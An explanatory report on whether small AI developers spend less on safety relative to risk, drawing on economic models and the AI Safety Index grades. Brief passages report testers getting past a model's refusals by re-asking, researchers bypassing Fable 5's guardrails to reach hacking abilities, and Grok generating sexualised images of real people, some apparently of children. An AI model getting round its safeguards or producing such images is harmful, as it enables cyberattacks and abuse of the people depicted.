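# Do smaller AI developers spend less on safety per unit of risk?

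## What safety spending per unit of risk means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) spend part of their money, staff time and computing power on keeping their systems from doing harm. They test a model before release, watch for misuse afterwards and fix what goes wrong. A few of these companies employ thousands of people and earn tens of billions of dollars a year, while others employ a few hundred people and release models that are nearly as capable. Anyone deciding how to regulate these companies needs to know whether the small ones do less safety work than the large ones, relative to the harm their systems could cause. Looser rules for small firms make sense only if those firms pose small risks or already take enough care.

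Safety spending per unit of risk is a company's safety spending divided by the expected harm from its AI. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, added up over all the outcomes. A unit of risk is a fixed amount of expected harm, such as one dollar's worth of damage. Total spending can't answer the question, because a company with 5,000 employees will usually spend more on safety than one with 50. Nobody can look up expected harm in a company's accounts, so in practice people divide by something they can count, such as revenue, users or a model's score on capability tests. These measures can rank the same two companies in opposite orders.

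### What the money buys

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. An organisation that only uses a model is a deployer. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, for some of its simpler work. In this case, Moonshot is the developer and DoorDash is a deployer.

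Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing a developer uses to find, prevent or respond to harm from its systems. Part of it goes to evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes how the institute tests hacking ability. Testers give each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest require at least ten years' experience. Each model also gets ten runs at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and the testers record how many steps the model completes.

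A single long run on that network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Ten runs with the most expensive model would cost about $850, so computing is a small expense. Most of the money presumably goes to the experts who build the network and interpret the results.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. An evaluator might measure how good a model is at hacking, while a red-teamer would try to get past the protections that should stop it from hacking for the wrong person. Sometimes this takes no skill. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Red-teaming can also have large consequences. According to Gordon, researchers at Amazon found a way past the guardrails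 on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and reached the hacking abilities of the restricted model underneath, after which the US government temporarily put export controls on both. A developer can use its own staff for this work or pay outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, reports that Meta, for example, offers bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) that cover catastrophic risks.

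Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, reporting and correcting a harmful event. The case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much of this work a firm has to set up in advance. In December 2025 xAI made Grok's image-editing tools available to anyone with an account on the social network X, and users began making sexualised pictures of real people. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's filters typically caught child abuse material by matching it against a database of known illegal images, which a newly edited picture would not necessarily match. They also reported that X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to call. The company restricted image generation to paying accounts and announced that it would block such images wherever they were illegal, but the reporters found that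 people in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. Musk said that when people trick Grok into something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

Some spending is hard to classify as either safety or product development. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could record the cost under either heading.

### Four measures of size

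"Small" needs defining too. People measure a developer's size by headcount, revenue, number of users, or the computing power it uses to train its models, and a firm can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

Moonshot is the clearest example of a firm that is small by only some measures. It had roughly 300 employees when it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. OpenAI had 4,500 when it planned to grow to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. The revenue gap is far larger. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* puts the combined annualised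 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August, about 350 times as much.

The models differed little in capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures collected in codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Claude Opus 4.8, from a company many times Moonshot's size, scored 55.7.

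Training computing, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is an unreliable way to relate a firm's size to its model's power, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same computing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement claims an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over the previous generation, Kimi K2. If that is right, a limit on computing that made sense for K2 would allow a considerably stronger model one generation later. Spending on computing is no substitute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but that total covers the whole company and gives little indication of what went into any one model.

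xAI diverges in the other direction. Grok has about 117 million monthly users, and xAI had $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, Social Media Today reported. Yet for most of that year, two people with knowledge of the company told Siddiqui and colleagues, the team charged with preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, consisted of "just two or three people". OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The count leaves out some people with related duties, among them a small group of senior leaders and the separate safety teams at X, and xAI started recruiting for safety roles after the scandal over Grok's images. Even so, the Future of Life Institute, working from evidence up to June 2026, found no sign of "a meaningful safety team" there.

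Neither company is typical, and two cases are too few to establish a general pattern. But they do show that a developer's size is not a reliable guide to its safety effort or to how powerful its model is.

The figures are also less comparable than they appear. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, which gathers them from company statements and press reports, lists many caveats. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while annual recurring revenue leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI counts only the AI division's staff for Google, but its total for OpenAI includes support workers whose counterparts at Google may work elsewhere in the company. Some firms publish weekly users and others monthly users. Size also depends on what counts as part of the company. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which had $18.67 billion of revenue in 2025, according to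 Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and SpaceX's AI unit includes the social network X. The revenue of Grok's developer is therefore $18.67 billion if one counts all of SpaceX, $3.2 billion if one counts only the AI unit, and less if one excludes X.

### Two invented firms

An invented example shows how much the comparison between firms depends on the choice of measure. Firm A has $10 billion of revenue, 200 million users and a safety budget of $300 million a year. Firm B has $50 million of revenue, 1 million users and a safety budget of $3 million a year. Suppose each firm's model, before any safety work, has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping someone cause $100 billion of damage. The expected harm from that catastrophe is then $10 million a year for each firm.

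| Invented example | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Users | 200 million | 1 million |
| Safety spending | $300 million | $3 million |
| Spending as a share of revenue | 3% | 6% |
| Spending per user | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Spending per dollar of expected harm from the catastrophe | $30.00 | $0.30 |

The small firm spends twice as much on safety as the large firm per dollar of revenue or per user, but the large firm spends 100 times as much per unit of catastrophic risk. All of these figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the kind of harm one has in mind.

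Some harms grow with use. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Grok produced that many because it was available to the users of a large social network. With a hundredth of the users, it would have done roughly a hundredth of the damage. For harms like this, the number of users is a fair proxy for risk, and revenue is a rougher one.

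Other harms depend mainly on what the model can do. If a model can break into a company network, one malicious user is enough to cause harm, regardless of how many other customers use it to write emails. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Those networks have no defenders fighting back, so the results probably overstate every model's ability. By October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 leading the models that anyone can download. A developer with a modest user base can therefore pose almost as much risk of this kind as the largest companies did half a year earlier.

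Real developers pose both kinds of harm at once, and a little algebra shows which kind decides the comparison. Let *h* be the everyday expected harm from each million users and *K* the expected harm from the catastrophe. Firm A's total risk is 200*h* + *K*, and Firm B's is *h* + *K*. Firm A spends more per unit of total risk whenever

300 / (200*h* + *K*) > 3 / (*h* + *K*),

which works out as *K* > 1.01*h*. So the large firm comes out ahead as soon as the catastrophe adds slightly more expected harm than one million users do in the ordinary way. With *K* at $10 million, the switch comes when everyday harm falls below about $9.90 per user per year. At that point the catastrophe makes up only half of one percent of Firm A's total risk, but half of Firm B's. People who disagree about whether small developers are careless may agree entirely about the budgets and differ only over *K*.

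Two assumptions in the example are questionable. The first is that both firms face the same probability of catastrophe. Firm A has more users, so the chance that one of them is dangerous is higher, which would raise its risk. But an attacker can choose whichever model has weaker safeguards, so Firm B's risk may not be lower in proportion to its user count. The second assumption is that risk is measured before any safety work. If it were measured afterwards, a firm whose precautions worked very well would have almost no risk left to divide by, and would appear to be wasting money.

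### Why spending is not safety

The ratio measures effort, which may not reduce risk. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, says a developer can become safer by giving up more for safety or by finding techniques that achieve more safety for the same sacrifice. Budgets measure only the first, and only roughly. The essay also warns that a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will tend to spend on whatever satisfies them, so some of the money goes to "safety theater" or unrelated problems.

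According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. The tools were released anyway, but the teams' salaries still count as safety spending.

Safety budgets can just as easily understate a developer's precautions, because some of the most effective ones never appear in them. Redwood Research counts holding back a model whose risks a developer cannot manage as part of what the developer gives up. Keeping the image editor off X would have required no extra safety staff, but xAI would have given up growth. Average daily downloads of Grok rose 72% in the first 19 days of January 2026, compared with the same days in December. A small firm that declines to build a dangerous feature can appear to underspend on safety next to a large one that builds it and hires 50 people to monitor it.

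Spending is still worth counting because catastrophes are too rare to be a basis for comparing firms, and a developer's promises are weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### Open-weight models

The count gets harder again when a developer releases an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Open release has benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research that need access to the parameters, but AISI points out that it permanently removes most of the safeguards that work after release. The developer can't monitor use, ban a customer, patch a weakness or withdraw the model on other people's machines, as it could with a closed model. Anyone who holds a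 copy can also often undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

Releasing a model's weights openly spreads its users and spending across many firms. Gordon (2026) explained in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that outside companies can host Chinese open-weight models without paying for them. This is part of the appeal for a developer short of chips, because hosting platforms can serve users it could not, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes of Kimi K3. Moonshot's user figures will leave out the people who use the model through other hosts, and its safety budget will leave out whatever those hosts spend on monitoring them.

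Firms that modify a model can count as developers too. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, from the investment firm Heavybit, quotes a Cursor executive as saying that roughly a quarter of the training computing came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own work. That is surely substantial modification, so Cursor is a developer as well. It is aiming for about $6 billion of revenue in 2026, some twenty times Moonshot's annual rate in June. If Composer 2 causes harm, one could divide Moonshot's safety spending, Cursor's, or the sum of the two by that harm. Depending on the choice, the result could suggest a careless small developer, a careless large one, or a respectable shared effort.

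For harms that grow with use, the spending to count is probably that of the firm serving the users, since it can still monitor them and cut off their access. For harms that depend on capability, the original developer's spending before release matters most, because nobody can recall copies of the model afterward.

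## What economic theory predicts about size and safety

Economists have several reasons to expect a small developer to take less care than a large one, and some reasons to expect the opposite. Theory alone can't settle the question, because the answer depends on facts about each firm, such as how much it owns and how close it is to running out of money. A firm's size and the number of rivals it has are separate factors in the models, though people often confuse them.

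### Fixed costs

A fixed cost doesn't grow with output. Experts who build a simulated company network to test a model's hacking ability do the same work whether the model has one million users or 200 million. Suppose such a test costs $2 million. In the earlier example, that would be 0.02% of Firm A's $10 billion revenue and 4% of Firm B's $50 million.

Whether Firm B should buy the test depends on the kind of harm. Suppose everyday harm is $1 per user per year and the test lets a developer reduce it by 5%. For $2 million, Firm A prevents $10 million of harm but Firm B prevents only $50,000, so Firm B is right to skip the test. Now suppose the test instead halves the risk of a catastrophe with an expected harm of $10 million at either firm. The test then prevents $5 million of harm and is worth buying at both, though it still costs Firm B 4% of its revenue. If Firm B would bear little of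 the harm itself, it will probably skip the test even though it should buy it.

So fixed costs can make a small firm's safety spending per dollar of revenue higher or lower than a large firm's, depending on whether the small firm buys the test or skips it.

Research is mostly a fixed cost too, since a new safety technique costs the same to invent however many people use the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that competition shrinks each firm's output, which lowers the return on research paid for in advance. Rivals can also copy much of the research, which further weakens the incentive to do it. But a small developer that does no safety research of its own can still use what larger companies publish, so a low research budget is weaker evidence of an unsafe product than a low testing budget.

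### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 loses everything whether an accident makes them liable for $30,000 or $100,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful.

In a simple version of the model, a firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

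*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*h*, *A*).

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *h* is the harm it would do and *A* is the firm's assets. The most a court can make the firm pay is min(*h*, *A*), the smaller of the harm and the assets. This version assumes strict liability, so the firm owes damages whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was.

For example, if amounts are in millions of dollars and *p*(*x*) = 0.1*e*^(−*x*), a firm that takes no care has a 10% chance of an accident, and each extra million dollars of care cuts the remaining chance by 63%. The firm spends until one more dollar of care would reduce its expected damages by only a dollar. This happens when 0.1*e*^(−*x*) · min(*h*, *A*) = 1, so it chooses *x* = ln(0.1 · min(*h*, *A*)). If the harm is $1,000 million, a firm with at least that much in assets spends ln 100 ≈ 4.6 million dollars on care, and a firm with $50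 million in assets spends ln 5 ≈ 1.6 million.

| Invented example, harm of $1,000 million | Ample assets | $50 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm can lose | $1,000 million | $50 million |
| Spending on care | $4.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Remaining chance of an accident | 0.1% | 2% |
| Remaining expected harm | $1 million | $20 million |
| Spending per dollar of expected harm before any care | 4.6 cents | 1.6 cents |

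The poorer firm spends about a third as much on care and leaves 20 times as much expected harm. Yet it would look conscientious if spending were measured as a share of assets, because it spends 3.2% of its assets on care, while a firm with $10 billion spends 0.05%. With less than $10 million of assets, it would spend nothing.

Judgment-proof firms also take on too many risky projects, as Shavell points out. The firm with $50 million expects to pay $1.6 million for care and $1 million in damages, so it will launch any product that earns more than $2.6 million. Even with full care, the total cost to the firm and everyone else would be $5.6 million. A product that earns $5 million and benefits nobody but the firm therefore shouldn't exist, but the small firm will launch it. Shavell (2005) revisited this problem when comparing minimum asset requirements with compulsory insurance. That model is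 about individuals, but many of its conclusions should carry over to firms.

How much a firm spends on safety also depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the efficient $4.6 million, spending that much frees the firm from all liability, which is a much bigger reward than a slightly lower chance of having to pay. With the numbers above, any firm with more than about $368 million of assets would comply, even though $368 million would cover little more than a third of the harm. The firm with $50 million would still prefer to be negligent, since that costs it $2.6 million instead of $4.6 million.

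However, when an accident bankrupts a firm, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims. In effect the victims pay for part of the care, and in theory a poor firm could even take too much of it. Trout notes that this matters less the rarer the accident. In the example, allowing for it changes the small firm's choice only from $1.61 million to $1.60 million.

Real courts are also less reliable than the formula assumes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes small young companies that sell AI legal advice to thousands of people and own too little to cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error. Many of them disclaim liability in their terms of service. Their customers would need legal help to sue, and they came to the service because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Some of these companies may deploy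 AI rather than develop it, but the same obstacles could protect developers from lawsuits too. If a victim in the worked example has only a one in ten chance of collecting, the rich firm cuts its spending on care from $4.6 million to $2.3 million and the poor firm cuts its spending to zero.

Outside AI, the evidence for the judgment-proof effect is fairly strong. It comes mainly from studies of environmental accidents, including one of oil and gas drilling in Texas.

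### Large developers can be judgment-proof too

Hardly any company could pay for a harm in the trillions of dollars. In mid-2025, according to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. If a developer with $300 billion risks causing a harm of $2 trillion, the efficient level of care in the formula is ln 200,000 = 12.2, but the developer chooses ln 30,000 = 10.3. This makes the chance of catastrophe almost seven times what it would be at the efficient level of care. For a firm with $50 million, the chance is 40,000 times what it would be at that level.

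The dollar figures here are not realistic, because the formula lets $12 million of safety spending nearly eliminate a $2 trillion risk. But the direction of the result holds for any technology in which more care reduces the chance of an accident. If the harm is large enough, every developer is judgment-proof to some degree, meaning it could not pay for all the damage, and poorer developers could pay for less of it.

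Trout tested the idea on AI companies by asking which could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The four giants almost certainly could, but startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. Most of what these startups own is software, brand and the expertise of their staff, which is hard to turn into money for victims. Many of the staff work in California, where the law lets them leave for a competitor at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases because they might have been able to raise the money from investors.

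Trout had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but later concluded that it was not. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so one would expect self-interest to favour the opposite conclusion, although Trout still favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes. The article's figures are also out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $105 billion a year, so they must be better able to pay damages than they were in 2025. The same can't be said of a developer like Moonshot, with revenue of $300 million a year.

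The $20 billion figure also comes from the limits of the insurance market, not from an estimate of the harm AI could cause. The four giants would fail the test too if the liability were $2 trillion.

### Fear of ruin

In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only what it owns today. But the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose the profits it would have made later. Trout describes work in which the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added this loss to the theory and found that fear of bankruptcy can lead a firm to take more care than is efficient.

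Suppose the firm with $50 million of assets also has future profits worth $2 billion to its owners. An accident would now cost them $2.05 billion, which is more than the harm, so they spend $5.3 million (ln 205) on care. The rich firm spends only $4.6 million, because it would pay the damages and stay in business. Most of the value of AI startups likewise lies in the future. In early 2025, investors valued xAI at about 800 times its annual revenue.

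The same motive can also reduce care, because a company can fail commercially as well as through an accident. Suppose each million dollars spent on care raises the chance that the firm runs out of money or falls behind its rivals by two percentage points. Two percent of $2 billion is $40 million, so a million dollars of care costs the owners $41 million in total. They cut their spending to ln 5 = $1.6 million, the same amount as when they had no future to protect. If the commercial danger is any greater, they spend even less.

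Trout thinks many AI startups are in this second position. They lose money quickly and depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so falling behind is a more pressing threat than a rare catastrophe.

Evidence from water pollution points the same way. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt. The rate at which they released pollutants beyond their legal limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level once they had filed. Fear of bankruptcy evidently didn't make these firms careful. But all of them failed, so we can learn little from them about a young company with excellent prospects.

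### Reputation

Large firms have more customers to lose, and reporters and regulators have more reason to watch them. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) uses this difference to analyze entry into the language-model market. It assumes that an established company suffers reputational damage unless its model is safe enough, while a newcomer can more easily avoid such damage. Under this assumption, the newcomer may need far less training data to enter the market than the established company has. One reason is that extra data improves a model more slowly once the dataset is large and the developer has to pursue both safety and performance.

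If the model is right, lighter pressure on small firms increases competition in the market and reduces the care firms take. But the difference in pressure is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence that the difference exists. Bad publicity also does not reliably drive users away from a developer. Downloads of Grok, for example, rose during the scandal over its sexualised images.

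Concern for reputation gives developers the most reason to invest in safety when the victim is a customer. A business whose coding agent introduces a serious bug can switch to another supplier, but someone harmed by a stranger's use of a model has no business to withdraw. Trout points out that a catastrophe could also damage the whole industry's reputation. A small developer would bear only a small part of that loss.

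### Races to be first

In racing models, firms cut corners on safety because finishing first is worth so much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI and looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In this model, more teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

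A hypothetical contest illustrates how adding rivals can make AI less safe. Each firm divides its budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on speed. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of the winner's budget spent on safety, and if the AI is unsafe, nobody gets the prize. With *n* equal firms, each does best by spending (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its budget on speed. That leaves 67% for safety with two firms, 56% with five and 53% with ten, so the chance of disaster rises from 33% with two firms to 47% with ten.

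Doubling every firm's budget changes none of these figures, so ten large firms would race as recklessly as ten small ones. An industry can have many large firms or a few small ones, so evidence that competition harms safety is not evidence that small firms are less safe.

Relative size does matter in this contest. If one firm has ten times the budget of the other, the large firm spends 83% of its budget on safety and the small firm spends 56%. The large firm will probably win anyway, so it gains little from extra speed and has more to lose from an unsafe victory. The chance of disaster is 23%, compared with 33% for two equal firms.

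Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a fuller model in which firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a smaller share to safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Because the pool is fixed, each firm also gets smaller as the number grows, so this result alone can't separate the effect of firm size from the effect of having more competitors.

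In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have enough for both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk instead. Firms then keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. So larger firms are safer in this model only if there aren't too many of them.

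*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies speed and holds safety effort fixed. In its model, each lab gets the full benefit of moving faster but counts only its own share of the extra danger. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab adds its own fixed danger, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

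In some models, developers don't always race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed over time, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. They race when the risk is low and hold back without government intervention when it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible. In the cautious outcome, a firm that is behind still races to catch up, while the leader may pause. A small developer that is also behind therefore has the least reason to be careful, but a small developer near the frontier, such as Moonshot, may not count as behind.

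The models also differ on the effects of secrecy. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams that know more about each other run greater risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. The difference probably comes from timing. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* make only one decision each, so they can't reward a rival's caution later.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between launching now and testing privately first. Launching early wins a larger share of the market, which can start a race to the bottom. The race becomes more likely as the early advantage grows and as the firms' technologies become more alike. But if private tests are unreliable, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's launch, and then too few firms launch. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an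 unsafe product after one period. A developer can't withdraw open weights after releasing them, so an early mistake would be worse than the model assumes.

### Suppliers and their customers

A developer's place in the supply chain can matter as much as its size. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service chatbots. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for safety training. When an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

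Each agency has a strong reason to invest in safety, because fewer errors lower its costs and let it take customers from the others. Part of that gain is the other agencies' loss, so together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier's safety work helps all the agencies, but the supplier recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little.

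The supplier can be the smaller company. Moonshot supplied the base for Cursor's Composer 2 model, and Cursor expects revenue about twenty times Moonshot's. A developer that gives its weights away presumably recovers even less of the benefit than one that charges fees. Tsoy's model covers frequent, modest errors but not catastrophes, which the agencies' concern for their reputations would do much less to prevent.

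### Why equal ratios are the wrong target

Requiring every developer to spend the same amount on safety per unit of risk would still be inefficient if the next dollar prevented more harm at one firm than at another. For example, if the next dollar would prevent $6 of expected harm at one firm and $1 at another, moving a dollar from the second to the first would reduce expected harm by $5 without raising total spending. Such gains are possible until the next dollar would prevent the same amount of harm at every firm.

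Under the formula above, a firm that starts with $100 million of expected harm should spend $4.6 million on safety, or 4.6 cents per dollar of risk. A firm that starts with $10 million should spend $2.3 million, or 23 cents per dollar, which is five times the larger firm's rate. If the smaller firm spent at the larger firm's rate, it would spend $460,000, and its next dollar would prevent about $6.30 of harm.

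Firms also differ in how much safety their money buys. Suppose two firms each start with $100 million of expected harm, but the second must spend four times as much as the first to achieve the same reduction. The efficient spending is $4.6 million at the first firm and $12.9 million at the second, which leaves $5 million of expected harm in total. Splitting the same money equally leaves more than $11 million. Trout, citing the economist Daniel Spulber, notes that a uniform legal standard of care has a similar flaw when firms' costs differ.

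A small developer's low ratio of safety spending to risk could therefore be efficient, while a developer with a high ratio could still be spending too little. At the judgment-proof firm with $50 million of assets, one more dollar of care would have prevented $20 of expected harm, compared with $1 at the rich firm. Comparing real developers this way would require knowing how much risk the next safety hire or month of testing would remove.

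## Expert ratings of AI companies

Outsiders can't see how much risk a developer's next safety hire would remove, but they can grade what the developer publishes. The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes one broad set of grades. The smallest companies in its index get poor grades, as one would expect if small developers neglect safety, but so do some very rich companies. A company's home country and attitude to risk may explain its grade as much as its size does.

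### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It used the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

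Reviewers applied the same absolute standard to every company, from startups to Google, and did not adjust the grades for how much harm each company's models could do.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C- | B- |
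| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment is the domain closest to safety spending as defined here, since it covers evaluations, outside testing and bug bounties. The top three companies document their tests, let outsiders examine models before release and pay people who find flaws. The reviewers found almost nothing to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

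### Grades and company size

The available figures on company size come from different dates and support only a rough ordering. In the table below, the revenue figures are from Epoch AI, Social Media Today and Axios, OpenAI's headcount is from The Decoder, and the asset estimates are Trout's.

| Company | Overall score | Parent company | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | None | $105 billion of annualised revenue together with OpenAI, August 2026 |
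| OpenAI | 2.28 | None | 4,500 employees before its planned expansion in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Alphabet | Alphabet's net assets: hundreds of billions of dollars, mid-2025 |
| Meta | 1.32 | None | Net assets: hundreds of billions of dollars, mid-2025 |
| xAI | 0.65 | SpaceX | $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025 (all of SpaceX: $18.67 billion) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | None | Plausibly unable to survive a $20 billion liability, mid-2025 |

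Of the other three, Alibaba Cloud belongs to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, while Z.ai and DeepSeek are far smaller.

The bottom of the ranking gives some support to the simple claim that smaller companies do worse. The three smallest companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, have an average score of 0.56 and rank fifth, eighth and ninth out of nine. Those ranks add up to 22, and only four of the 84 possible sets of three ranks have a total that high or higher. If size had nothing to do with the grades, the three smallest companies would do at least this badly about one time in 21.

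Above that level, the claim fails. The three companies that belong to technology giants (Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud) average 1.40, while the three large AI startups (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) average 1.86. Meta and Alibaba both employ far more people than Anthropic and score much lower. The startups' scores also vary widely. xAI has a rich parent company and billions in revenue, but it gets a failing grade, with a score about a quarter of Anthropic's.

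The Future of Life Institute found large companies skipping both expensive and cheap precautions, so a lack of money may not be the only reason small developers skip them. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, and they are presumably expensive because they need human participants. A whistleblower policy costs little to publish, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. Google DeepMind and Meta disclose neither their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) nor a specification of how the model should behave. xAI has released some of its system prompts, despite its failures elsewhere.

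Lack of money is a more plausible explanation for weak testing, because developers of any size have to pay for specialists. But it can't explain Alibaba's F.

### Incident response at Z.ai

Z.ai is the best counterexample among the small companies. The institute's survey listed five parts of an emergency response and asked which ones each company had in place. Z.ai claimed all five:

- the ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, which it had tested in the past year
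- the ability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular features quickly, also tested
- at least one full live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- contacts at government agencies and a procedure for reaching them within 24 hours

The reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". The company also reported a safety team with ten or more technical staff, so a small team can apparently set up many safety measures, at least formally.

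These answers come from Z.ai, and the institute could not verify them. The plan also can't be applied to downloaded copies of Z.ai's open-weight models, so it protects the public less than it would at a company with closed models. Z.ai has not published a safety framework, and it received failing grades in both risk assessment and governance.

### Grades can change faster than size

Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth in the December 2025 edition, followed by Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Half a year later, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and its grade from D to D+. xAI had fallen to seventh and its grade from D to F.

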